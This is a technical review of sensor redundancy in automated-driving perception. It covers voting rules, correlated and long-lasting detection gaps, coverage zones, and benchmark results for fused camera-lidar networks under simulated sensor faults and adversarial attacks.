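Suppose a car is waiting to turn left while an oncoming car, 60 metres away, approaches at 15 metres per second. The oncoming car will arrive in 4 seconds and the turn takes 5, so the waiting car must not go. Its software calculates the oncoming car's speed from two positions half a second apart, and small errors in both make that car seem to have moved 5 metres instead of 7.5. The software therefore estimates a speed of 10 metres per second and an arrival time of 6 seconds, and the waiting car turns into the other's path even though every channel has correctly reported a vehicle. Salay and colleagues use a similar left turn to show how repeated position errors can create a hazard.

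Sideways errors can be just as serious. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) puts the critical size at about 1 metre, because an error that large may cause the software to assign a vehicle to the wrong lane.

An object's class matters because it affects what the object might do next. A radar may detect an obstacle that the camera misses but be unable to tell whether it is a parked motorcycle or a pedestrian. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer et al., 2023) uses such a disagreement to construct alternative scenes, for example one for each possible class, whereas a vote between radar and camera would keep only the winning answer. The method then estimates how likely the car's planned path is to be dangerous in those scenes when it looks safe in the perceived one. A missed car adds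 much more risk if it is on the planned path than if it is beside it.

The binary model can include distance and speed errors if each channel is judged on a more specific question, such as whether the vehicle ahead is closer than the safe distance. Oboril and colleagues count a dangerous error when the true distance is below the required distance but the perceived distance is above it. An undetected vehicle counts as infinitely far away. If the car needs 35 metres and the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, a reading of 38 metres counts as a miss, but a reading of 33 metres does not.

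The miss rate then depends on the traffic as well as the detector. The same 8-metre error is harmless if the vehicle ahead is 80 metres away. In their highway study, Oboril and colleagues considered distance and speed errors negligible compared with complete misses, but these errors may not be negligible in a left turn, where the decision depends on another vehicle's speed.

Piazzoni and colleagues used a simulator to test how position errors affect the Apollo driving software. Random errors of up to 12 percent in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction made little difference to how closely the car approached a pedestrian. This is weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because in one of the two scenarios Apollo failed even with almost perfect perception.

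### Did both sensors see the same pedestrian?

A late-fusion system that votes on individual objects first has to work out which detections come from the same object. *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes one procedure. The software matches new lidar detections to objects it is already tracking, does the same for camera detections, and then looks for nearby pairs among the remaining detections. The procedure assumes that each sensor produces at most one detection per object.

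Radar can cause the opposite problem by merging nearby objects into one, as *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) shows. If two pedestrians cross side by side and the radar reports one object, that detection counts as a vote for at most one of them.

Matching can also fail when the sensors have detected the right object. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the lidar measures 40 metres, the camera estimates 44, and the radar misses her. If the software matches only detections within 2 metres of each other, it treats the lidar and camera detections as separate objects with one vote each. A "two of three" rule discards both, so the car misses the pedestrian even though two channels detected her. An "any channel" rule keeps both, so the car also reacts to a nonexistent second pedestrian.

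*Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) reports such ghost objects in a related setting, where a car combines its own sensor data with data received by radio from other vehicles. Errors in satellite positioning greatly increased the number of ghosts. Matching objects by appearance as well as position can help. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), this prevented the software from pairing a car in the camera image with a spurious radar object nearby. But the combined output still showed the spurious object as a person.

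A fault in matching detections across channels affects all the channels at once. Suppose three independent channels each miss 1 percent of obstacles, and a misalignment prevents any matching in another 1 percent of encounters. The miss rate of a two-of-three vote then rises from 0.03 to 1.03 percent, about 35 times as high, but testing each channel separately would not reveal the increase. Possenti and colleagues warn that drifting sensor alignment combined with an outside disturbance can look like ordinary clutter, and that fusion may accept the misaligned objects.

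Channels that vote only on whether to brake do not need to match the objects they detect. If the camera reports a pedestrian on the left and the lidar reports one on the right, both vote for braking, and stopping is safe for either pedestrian. But steering around an obstacle requires knowing the obstacle's location.

### How long does a miss last?

To vary the length of gaps in detection, Piazzoni and colleagues used a Markov chain, a model in which the detector switches at random between detecting and missing an object. If a gap lasts L frames on average, it continues from one frame to the next with probability 1 − 1/L. For a detector that misses a share p of all frames, the probability that a gap of at least k frames starts in any given frame is

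(p/L) × (1 − 1/L)^(k − 1).

In the earlier example of a stopped car, fourteen consecutive misses led to a crash. The table shows how often a detector misses at least fourteen frames in a row if it misses 10 percent of frames overall and the camera or lidar runs at 20 frames a second. With two channels under the "any channel" rule, the car misses an object only while both channels miss it.

| Average gap | One channel | Two independent channels | Improvement |
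|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | every 2.3 hours | every 14 years | 55,000 times |
| 5 frames | every 45 seconds | every 77 minutes | 100 times |
| 20 frames | every 19 seconds | every 3.2 minutes | 10 times |

In every row, the single channel misses 10 percent of frames and the pair misses 1 percent. Long gaps therefore reduce the benefit of a second channel even if the channels are independent.

Gaps can last much longer than fourteen frames. Kaul and colleagues describe a case in which BEVFusion, a network that merges camera and lidar features, produced no matching box for a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Both vehicles slowed to a stop during the recording, and moderate braking would have been enough to avoid a collision. They also count badly misplaced boxes as misses, so the network may have detected the vehicle but put it in the wrong place.

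In Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations, the car followed another vehicle towards a red light. The car avoided more collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as the gaps were short.

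Piazzoni and colleagues designed another test to reproduce the failure in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The car detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, so its detector would have received a perfect yes-or-no score, but it often lost the link to earlier detections. Each time, the software treated her as a new object and could not calculate her speed. As the probability of losing the link approached 50 percent, the car stopped predicting that she would cross its path and did not brake.

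Counting encounters instead of frames solves only part of the problem, because a car can fail to brake even when two of its channels each detect a pedestrian in time. Suppose a car brakes only when two channels report a pedestrian at the same time. The camera detects her from 60 to 45 metres away and then loses her, the lidar detects her from 40 metres onwards, and the radar misses her. The camera and the lidar each report her early enough for the car to stop, but their detections never overlap, so the car does not brake.

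### Sensors that look in different directions

A single miss rate per channel also ignores the area each sensor covers. For example, a car might join a motorway at 80 kilometres an hour while traffic approaches from behind at 130. The gap between them shrinks by about 14 metres every second, so if the merge takes six seconds, the car has to see at least 83 metres back. If its rear lidar has a range of 50 metres, the lidar can't detect a vehicle 80 metres away, so a "no" from it doesn't rule one out.

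A plain "two of three" vote would still count the lidar's "no" against the camera and radar, but Chair and Varshney's weighted vote would ignore it. The weight of a "no" is ln(m/(1 − f)), which is zero beyond the lidar's range because m is 1 and f is 0 there. To apply this weight, the software has to track which area each sensor covers at that moment, excluding any part that a truck or dirt blocks.

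*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls this "incomplete multisensor redundancy", Cassel and colleagues' term for sensors that each capture different parts of the information a car needs. It also cites Ye and Wang, who calculated the required detection ranges and angles from the shape of motorway entrances. A car can therefore have good perception overall but too little in the direction that matters for a particular manoeuvre.

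Piazzoni and colleagues suggest dividing a vehicle's surroundings into zones by which sensors cover them, and measuring errors separately in each zone. A vehicle might have three channels in front, two behind and only one close to its rear corners, so test results from the front would not support a claim about redundancy at the corners.

### Why is a fused network not an ensemble?

In late fusion, engineers can add positions, durations and zones to the binary model because each channel still produces its own detection result. A network with feature-level fusion produces only one result for all its sensors, so engineers have no separate miss rates to multiply and no error correlation to measure.

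An engineer could try to measure the lidar's share by giving the network blank camera images. This would show how the network performs without a camera, but not how it uses the lidar when the camera works. With a normal image, camera features might suppress lidar evidence that would have been sufficient alone, or strengthen lidar evidence that would have been too weak alone, as with the pedestrian in the dark coat.

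Under late fusion with an "any channel" rule, the car reports every obstacle that at least one channel reports, so its miss rate cannot exceed that of its best channel, however correlated the channels' misses are. A fused network has no such guarantee. It may still be more accurate, but a developer has to test the whole network to find out.

Gottschalk and colleagues list six ways to build a perception system from several sensors and neural networks. They conclude that the two designs with a single network are suitable only for direct testing. The others could benefit from redundancy, but only if the correlation between errors is extremely low.

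| Design | Separate verdicts | Can tests of each channel support a claim about the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One sensor, one network | None | No |
| 2. One sensor, several networks | One per network | Only with very low correlation, although all networks share the sensor |
| 3. All sensors, one fusing network | None | No |
| 4. All sensors, several fusing networks | One per network | Only with very low correlation, although all networks share every sensor |
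| 5. One network per sensor, results combined afterwards | One per sensor | Only with very low correlation, with weather and labels as possible shared causes |
| 6. Several networks per sensor, results combined afterwards | One per network, grouped by sensor | Only with very low correlation, which is more plausible between sensors than within a group |

A car with design 3 may have many more sensors than a car with design 2, but its safety can't be argued channel by channel. Design 2 gives separate verdicts, but they can't be treated as independent, because Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 for similar networks. In design 4, mud on the camera affects the input of every network. Design 6 could have three sensors with five networks each, and treating each group of five as one channel is safer than counting 15 independent channels, which would greatly overstate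 the redundancy.

Engineers who test a fused network directly can still analyse it in the same way as a single sensor, so crash counts are not their only useful evidence. However, they lose the large reduction in required testing that comes from multiplying the failure rates of independent sensors.

### Permission to manoeuvre

The mathematics of voting also applies within a single sensor's output. Before a risky manoeuvre, an automated car checks many yes-or-no statements about its surroundings. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) treats the condition for permitting the manoeuvre as a Boolean combination of unreliable classifiers, joining their answers with "and", "or" and "not". Each classifier reports whether a certain type of object occupies one cell of a grid around the car.

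In the main example, the car may drive around an obstacle through the oncoming lane only if the obstacle blocks its own lane and there is no pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the relevant part of the oncoming lane. The second condition covers five rows of cells, with different distances for each type of road user, and requires 635 separate checks. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the car would recognise an empty lane as clear only about once in 590 attempts.

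Fränzle and Hein reduce such errors by using known facts about the world. Suppose the car checks 15 cells directly ahead for a flat obstacle, and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six of them. The tests "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" would always give the same answer if perception were perfect, but they have very different error rates when it is imperfect. The table assumes that each cell's classifier has an 85 percent chance of detecting an obstacle there and a 20 percent chance of reporting one in an empty cell.

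| Occupied cells required | False positives with no obstacle | Detection of one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

If one occupied reading is enough to report an obstacle, the car avoids a false positive only when all 15 empty cells are read correctly. The chance of that is 0.8^15, or 3.5 percent, so the car reports a non-existent obstacle in the other 96.5 percent of cases. Requiring six occupied readings cuts the false positive rate to 6.1 percent, less than a third of the 20 percent rate for an individual cell, while detection remains almost as good as for an individual cell.

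Whether this is an improvement depends on the manoeuvre. The stricter rule prevents many unnecessary swerves but misses one obstacle in six. If the car used the same rule to check the oncoming lane before overtaking, it could miss one vehicle in six and pull out in front of it. A lower threshold is safer there, even though it will often prevent the car from overtaking when the lane is free.

The rewriting also depends on the assumption about size. If an obstacle covered only three cells, the six-cell rule would detect it 34 percent of the time. A partly hidden obstacle or an unusual piece of debris could easily violate this assumption.

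To find the best condition, Fränzle and Hein list every combination of occupied and empty cells and mark those that cannot occur in the real world. The condition can be either true or false for these impossible combinations, but the choice matters because perception errors can make the car detect them. They use integer linear optimisation to choose the answers that maximise the true positive rate while keeping false positives below a set limit. The list doubles with every additional cell and becomes impractical above about 20 cells, so they propose grouping equivalent combinations. They had not yet tested the method experimentally.

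All these figures assume that errors in different cells are independent, which Fränzle and Hein acknowledge is unrealistic for neighbouring cells. If all 15 cells always erred together, for example because of a shared shadow, the false positive rate would be 20 percent whether the rule required one cell or six. Fränzle and Hein also claim that results improve exponentially on a finer grid. With four times as many cells, a threshold of 21 out of 60 would give about 0.5 percent false positives and 99 percent detection if the cells were independent. But smaller neighbouring cells share more of the same light, laser points and network features, so independence becomes less plausible as the grid gets finer.

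### When is the binary model good enough?

The model is sound for late fusion when all channels are used to decide the same question about the same encounter, and each channel's output accounts for distance and time. For example, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. Three sensors vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian, and a sensor fails if it does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

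In an imagined test of 1,000 encounters, three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Werling and colleagues allow for the small sample by estimating the failure probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. They assume, only as a first step, that the failures are independent, in which case a "two of three" vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 successful stops.

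Unless it is known how often the channels fail together, the binary model can only give bounds on the combined miss rate. Under an "any channel" rule, for example, the combined miss rate is at most that of the best channel. A "two of three" rule can miss up to half the sum of the three miss rates, as long as that is below 100 percent. Three channels that each miss 1 percent of the time could therefore have a combined miss rate of 1.5 percent, which is worse than a single channel. In Werling and colleagues' example, the vote could fail in up to 0.3 percent of encounters, about 270 times the estimate for independent sensors.

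Modeling the dependence between sensor errors can narrow this range. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers a binomial model, which assumes that sensor errors are independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence by letting the error probability vary between encounters. For three channels that each miss 1 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, a majority vote has a miss rate of 0.29 percent under the beta-binomial model and 0.03 percent under the binomial model. The beta-binomial estimate is better only if the correlation comes from relevant tests, and the model still treats the channels as interchangeable.

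The binary model is misleading when engineers treat per-frame miss rates as per-encounter rates, or count a sensor as a channel in areas it cannot see. It is also misleading for manoeuvres such as a left turn if it records only whether an object is present. Multiplying the miss rates from separate single-sensor tests gives neither an estimate of a fused network's miss rate nor a bound on it.

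## What happens to a fused network when one sensor degrades, fails or is attacked?

A network with feature-level fusion has no separate channels to test, so engineers have to feed it faulty data and measure what it still detects. In such tests, the camera-lidar network BEVFusion loses little accuracy when 60 percent of the lidar points are missing, but it detects almost nothing when all of them are missing, even though its six cameras still work.

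### Why a network comes to depend on one sensor

Ordinary training makes the combined output accurate, but doesn't require each sensor's part of the network to work alone. Suppose a simple network estimates the distance to a pedestrian as a weighted sum of a lidar reading (typical error 0.1 metres) and a camera reading (typical error 2 metres). As in the earlier speed example, the best weights are proportional to the inverse squares of the errors, so the lidar gets 0.9975 and the camera 0.0025. If the lidar fails and its reading drops to zero, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears to be 0.1 metres away. A network trained on the camera alone would still estimate her distance as about 40 metres.

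Large networks can fail in a similar way. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the remaining error. Once the lidar features place most boxes correctly, little error is left to train the camera part, so it may never learn to locate objects by itself. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) calls this modality dominance, and also describes contamination, in which corrupted features from one sensor suppress valid evidence from the other. The layers after the merging step were trained only on data from two working sensors, so an array of zeros from a failed lidar is unlike any input they received in training.

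Some networks also use lidar distances to place the camera features on the grid, so losing the lidar disrupts the camera evidence too. *LiteFusion* (2025) says common fusion designs rely too heavily on lidar, and instead adds lidar to a camera detector.

### Simulated faults

Most of these tests use nuScenes, which contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. Researchers alter the sensor data but keep the original labels. They can replace images with zeros, remove lidar beams, or pair current images with lidar data from one to three frames earlier. To simulate fog, they blur the images and remove lidar points, especially distant ones.

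*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) uses eight faults at three severities. The table shows the mildest and most severe versions of five of them.

| Simulated fault | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Part of each camera image covered | 15% | 60% |
| Cameras without a picture | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Lidar beams left, out of 32 | 16 | 4 |
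| Missing sector of the lidar's view | 30° | 90° |
| Misalignment between camera and lidar | 0.23° and 4 cm | 2° and 20 cm |

Standard benchmarks for such faults include nuScenes-R, which concentrates on sensor failures; nuScenes-C, which adds weather, noise and motion blur; and MultiCorrupt, which has ten types of degradation. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that these benchmarks use different faults, severities, trained networks and evaluation software, so their published scores are not directly comparable.

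### How the scores work

The main score, mean average precision (mAP), measures how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are false. The evaluation software sorts the boxes by confidence and counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a labelled object of the same class. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

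Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The precision is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The fourth pedestrian, whom it never finds, counts as 0. In simplified form, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69 percent. For nuScenes, the software repeats the calculation for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and for ten object classes, and averages the results.

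The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, also measures how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds. It includes five average errors, for position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. With mAP between 0 and 1, the score is

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors) / 10,

where any error above 1 counts as 1. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, list an mAP of 0.702 for BEVFusion on the test set and errors of 0.261, 0.239, 0.329, 0.260 and 0.134. These give an NDS of 0.729, usually written as 72.9.

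Half of the NDS depends only on the objects a network detects, so the NDS can fall much less than mAP when the network starts to miss objects. The results below are therefore mostly in mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Studies can report very different scores for the same fault. BEVFusion scores 41.2 in Zhang and colleagues' tests with the lidar reduced to four beams, and 12.1 in Dong and colleagues' most severe beam test. Dong and colleagues give the number of remaining beams as four in one place and eight in another, but neither number would explain why their score is so much lower.

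### Losing part of a sensor's data

In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) removed lidar points at random and left the camera images clean. They did not retrain the network on faulty data.

| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone | Lidar and camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
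| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The camera-only version scored 35.6, so even with 90 percent of the lidar points missing, the fused network was much better than either sensor alone. Partly covering the camera lenses reduced the camera-only score from 35.6 to 20.9, but the fused score only fell from 68.5 to 65.7, which was still slightly better than clean lidar alone.

In one example with 90 percent of the lidar points missing, the fused version detected an object in the first sample, while the lidar-only version did not detect it until five samples later, when the object was closer. NuScenes has two labelled samples per second, so the delay was about 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres.

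Randomly removing lidar points is a mild test, because some points usually remain on every large object. Fog mainly removes distant points, and a blocked lidar can lose an entire sector. Zhang and colleagues limited the lidar to about a third of its normal field of view and left all six cameras working. BEVFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 20.2, so even with part of its lidar working, it did worse than a camera-only detector, which scored 32.6.

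### Losing a whole sensor

The next table shows what happens when every camera or the entire lidar fails. The scores for MambaFusion are estimated from the percentages that Narayanan and colleagues report. The other networks are versions of BEVFusion or designs that researchers compared with it.

| Network | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-only detector | – | 32.6 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
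| CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector | – | – | 56.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| BEVFusion trained with missing sensors | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | about 50 | about 64 | Narayanan and colleagues |

BEVFusion without lidar is far worse than the camera-only detector on the same recordings. Without cameras, it is about as good as CenterPoint, but CenterPoint is a much smaller network with a different design. The lidar-only version of BEVFusion in Kumar and colleagues' study scored 64.7, about eight points more than the fused network without cameras. This suggests that joint training weakened the lidar part too, although the two scores come from different studies.

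MambaFusion keeps 87.9 percent of its NDS without cameras and 79.7 percent without lidar. It keeps 85.2 percent of its mAP without cameras but only 67.3 percent without lidar, so losing lidar is more serious than the NDS suggests. Its mAP of about 50 without lidar is still higher than the 41.7 that Narayanan and colleagues list for BEVFormer, the camera-only detector on which they based MambaFusion's camera part. But they don't compare MambaFusion with versions trained on one sensor, so the study doesn't show whether joint training reduced its accuracy with a single sensor.

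Some of its figures are also inconsistent with each other. The NDS formula gives about 76.3 from the errors and mAP listed for MambaFusion on the test set, but the reported score is 77.2. The difference is small, though larger than many of the improvements reported in this field.

A fused network can also do worse with a damaged sensor than without it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests in heavy simulated snow (level four of five), BEVFusion scored 7.0 and CenterPoint 11.9, although BEVFusion was over ten points ahead on clean data. Both scores are very low, but they show that the corrupted camera images did not help. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same problem in a related task, labelling every point of a scene by object and class, where fusing a corrupted sensor could give worse results than using one reliable sensor.

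### Training with missing sensors

The most direct remedy is modality dropout, which removes one sensor's data from some training examples at random. In Zhang and colleagues' version, half of the examples contain data from both sensors, a quarter only camera images and a quarter only lidar points. Training reduces the network's error in all three situations, so the network can no longer rely on lidar alone.

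Dropout alone worked poorly for BEVFusion. It raised the score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1, but lowered the score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1 and the score without cameras from 56.2 to 44.1. The training schedule may be partly responsible. CMT, which merges sensor data differently, also uses dropout and scored 69.7 with both sensors, 37.8 without lidar and 61.0 without cameras in the same comparison. A network can therefore use dropout without losing ten points, but a developer cannot assume that adding it to an existing network won't lower the network's scores.

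*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on every example in three forms: camera and lidar together, camera only and lidar only. The network averages the two sensors' features when both are available. If one sensor is missing, the network passes on the other's features unchanged, so the later layers don't receive a mixture of real features and zeros.

| Network | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
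|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |

Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion outscored BEVFusion by almost as much as BEVFusion had fallen short of Kumar and colleagues' lidar-only version. It recovered less without lidar, perhaps because Essl and colleagues kept the first part of the camera network fixed during the new training. With both sensors, its mAP rose by half a point, but its NDS fell from 70.3 to 69.7. UniBEV did much better than SB-BEVFusion with cameras alone, but its mAP with both sensors was about three points lower.

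Training with missing sensors helps less when a faulty sensor keeps sending data, because the network averages bad features with good ones whenever both are available. Under severe motion blur, SB-BEVFusion raised the NDS from 49.9 to 52.0. With a mild reduction in lidar beams, it scored 62.2, slightly below BEVFusion's 63.4.

Essl and colleagues summarise robustness by dividing the score under each fault by the score on clean data, then averaging these ratios. This measure can favour a less accurate network. One of their versions had a higher NDS than the averaging version under 11 of 15 combinations of fault and severity, but its average ratio was lower, at 75.4 percent compared with 76.8 percent. MambaFusion's retained percentages have the same weakness, so developers should also compare the absolute scores.

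### Separate branches and reliability gates

Dropout trains a network to work without a sensor, but the network also needs a way to reduce a faulty sensor's influence while it is running. One solution is a gate, a small set of layers that calculates how much weight to give each sensor's features for the current data. MambaFusion calculates a gate value for every cell of its bird's-eye-view grid, using inputs that include the density of lidar points, the uncertainty of the camera's depth estimate, the agreement between camera views and the distance from the car. It also estimates the variance, or squared typical error, of each sensor's features in the cell, and gives less weight to features with a higher variance.

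In the pedestrian example, suppose such a network detects that the lidar has failed and raises its estimate of the lidar's error from 0.1 to 20 metres. The camera's weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.99, and the network places the pedestrian at 39.6 metres instead of 0.1. If the network still estimates the lidar's error as 0.1 metres, the weights stay the same and the gate does not help.

MambaFusion also uses dropout, removing sensors with a probability of 15 percent during training. Narayanan and colleagues do not report its score on clean data when trained without dropout, so the effect of dropout on that score is unknown. A separate module that corrects misalignment reduced the loss of NDS from 5.3 to 3.2 points when they rotated the cameras by one degree and moved them by 10 centimetres. In simulated snow, MambaFusion scored 65.2, while RoboFusion, an older network that was five points worse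 on clean data, scored 67.1. Snow affects both sensors, so giving one less weight makes the network rely more on degraded data from the other.

Zhang and colleagues combine dropout, a gate and a separate camera branch in their Grace-BEV design. It works in three steps:

1. One camera branch uses lidar distances to place image features on the grid, and another places them without lidar.
2. A router calculates a number α between 0 and 1 from the lidar features. The lidar-guided branch gets the weight α and the independent branch 1 − α.
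3. A gate adjusts each element of the combined camera features and the lidar features before the final layers detect objects.

The order of training matters. Zhang and colleagues first train the independent camera branch, then the router and gate, and finally the whole network. Without lidar, the finished network scores 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only detector from the first phase (32.6). When they skipped the first phase, the network had no trained camera branch to fall back on, and it scored 2.1 without lidar and only 23.4 with both sensors.

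On clean data with both sensors, Grace-BEV scores 68.3, compared with 66.9 for BEVFusion. The additional layers increase running time by about 0.05 milliseconds per frame, and training takes longer because it has three phases.

The router's output is not a reliable measure of sensor health. Its average α fell from 0.81 with working lidar to about 0.49 without any lidar data, so the lidar-guided branch still had almost half the weight. Zhang and colleagues state that α is not a calibrated estimate of reliability. A separate monitor that decides when the car should stop would therefore need other evidence.

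The router also uses one value of α for the whole scene, although a blocked lidar may fail in only one direction. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) similarly criticises several designs that estimate reliability for an entire sensor or scene. Cao and colleagues found that lidar's advantage over the camera was greater behind the vehicle than in front of it, even with ordinary data. They describe fusion networks' learned weights as neither characterised nor auditable, so a developer cannot easily check whether a network relies on the right sensor in each direction.

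*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) sends each possible object to a camera branch, a lidar branch or a fusion branch. A router chooses the branch by comparing information about the whole scene, such as weather and light, with the features around the object. For example, a distant pedestrian with few lidar points can go to the camera branch while a nearby car goes to the fusion branch.

Replacing a single fusion branch with three separate branches, without the router, lowered the score on clean data from 70.7 to 52.4. Adding the router brought the score back to 70.8, and adding information about the scene raised it to 71.1. Zhao and colleagues report that the router sends most objects to the camera branch when the lidar fails, but they do not give a detection score for a complete failure.

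SARFusion scored 69.2 in simulated fog, compared with 61.4 for CMT in the same study. But Dong and colleagues report 66.3 for CMT in fog on the same benchmark, so SARFusion's advantage could be 7.8 points or only 2.9, depending on which CMT score is correct.

Dong and colleagues add a module after the fusion step, without retraining the original network. The module corrects the merged features, reduces the influence of unreliable areas and fills in missing evidence. In tests with BEVFusion, it raised the score in low light from 58.8 to 63.2 and the score without cameras from 62.6 to 63.8. The score on clean data rose from 69.2 to 69.5, but running time increased by 8 percent.

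With most lidar beams missing, the module raised BEVFusion's score from 12.1 to 17.5, still only half the score of Kumar and colleagues' camera-only version. It also raised UniBEV's score from 25.6 to 33.8. This is consistent with the training results, because a correction after fusion can only use the camera evidence that the earlier layers preserved.

*ModalPatch* (2026) instead predicts a sensor's missing features from earlier frames and weights them by their uncertainty. It raised mAP by an average of 4.7 points when 10 percent of the sensor data was missing and 11.1 points when 30 percent was missing. This method can compensate for a short interruption, but earlier frames contain no information about a pedestrian who appears after the sensor has failed.

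### Attacks on fused perception

Unlike an accidental fault, an attack can use data chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests five fusion designs against eight kinds of manipulated camera image and three kinds of manipulated radar data. It concludes that adding a second sensor does not by itself make perception robust.

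These networks depend mainly on the camera, while most of the lidar fusion networks above depend mainly on lidar. They also filter radar detections, match them with camera detections and weight them by confidence. These steps limit the harm from bad radar data, but they also limit how much good radar data can correct a manipulated image. An attack on the dominant sensor can therefore defeat a network even when its other sensor is working.

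A single physical object can also affect several sensors at once, since the camera and lidar both respond to its shape and surface. In 2021, security researchers demonstrated objects that neither the camera part nor the lidar part of a fused system detected. Ignoring one of these sensors and relying on the other does not help against such an object. A network that also uses radar might still detect it, but only if the network gives the radar enough weight.

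The camera-radar study proposes that future designs estimate each sensor's reliability, check whether the sensors agree, and switch away from a sensor that becomes unreliable, but it does not measure how well these defences work. The networks in the previous sections use similar methods, but they were tested on accidental faults, not attacks. An attack may leave the number of lidar points and the brightness of the image unchanged, so a gate that relies on these signs could miss it. For instance, Grace-BEV's router uses only lidar features, so a manipulated image would not change α.

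A different problem with checking for agreement is that detectors can disagree without any attack. In the earlier comparison by Cao and colleagues, 31 percent of the labelled objects were found by only one of the two detectors. A car that treated every disagreement as an attack would constantly raise false alarms. More accurate detectors would disagree less often, but developers would still need to measure how often alarms are false and whether the car can respond safely.

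### From benchmark scores to collision risk

Simulated faults let researchers compare networks on identical scenes, but they simplify how sensors fail. Dirt can move across a lens, water can affect both a sensor and the air in front of it, and a fault may develop over several minutes. Zhang and colleagues say tests are still needed for real weather, surface contamination and more types of joint failure.

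Dong and colleagues tested their module on a real vehicle with one forward camera and a 32-beam lidar. It raised BEVFusion's score from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. This is evidence that the improvement extends beyond simulated faults, but the test used only 200 frames.

The scores also do not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. A box 3 metres from an object's true position counts as correct at the 4-metre limit, although an error of 1 metre may put a vehicle in the wrong lane. Averaging over ten classes can hide large differences between them. With both sensors working, MambaFusion scores 93.4 for pedestrians and 32.8 for construction vehicles. The overall score without lidar does not show which classes account for the drop.

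Most tests apply a fault separately to each recorded frame, so they do not show how long the network would keep missing an object or whether a tracker would keep following the object in the meantime. Recorded scenes also cannot show how the car's response would affect the outcome, because the camera's view stays the same even when the tested network would have slowed the car.

To estimate collision risk, an engineer needs to know how often each fault occurs and how often the car then detects an obstacle too late. Let u be the share of encounters with a faulty sensor, m the miss rate with working sensors and d the miss rate with a faulty one. The overall miss rate is

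(1 − u) × m + u × d.

Suppose the lidar is faulty in one encounter in 10,000, and the network misses every obstacle when it is. These faults alone would cause one miss per 10,000 encounters, 50 times the limit of one in 500,000 from the earlier braking example. Training that halved the share of obstacles missed during these faults would still leave the miss rate 25 times too high. To meet the limit, the network would have to miss fewer than 2 percent of obstacles during the faults, or the car would have to recognise the fault and stop before it had many more encounters.

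The same formula shows how much accuracy on clean data is worth giving up. Cutting d from 100 to 50 percent prevents five misses per 100,000 encounters. If the new training raised m by more than about five in 100,000, the car would miss more obstacles overall. A change in mAP does not show how much m has changed.

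## Which architectures turn extra sensors into lower risk?

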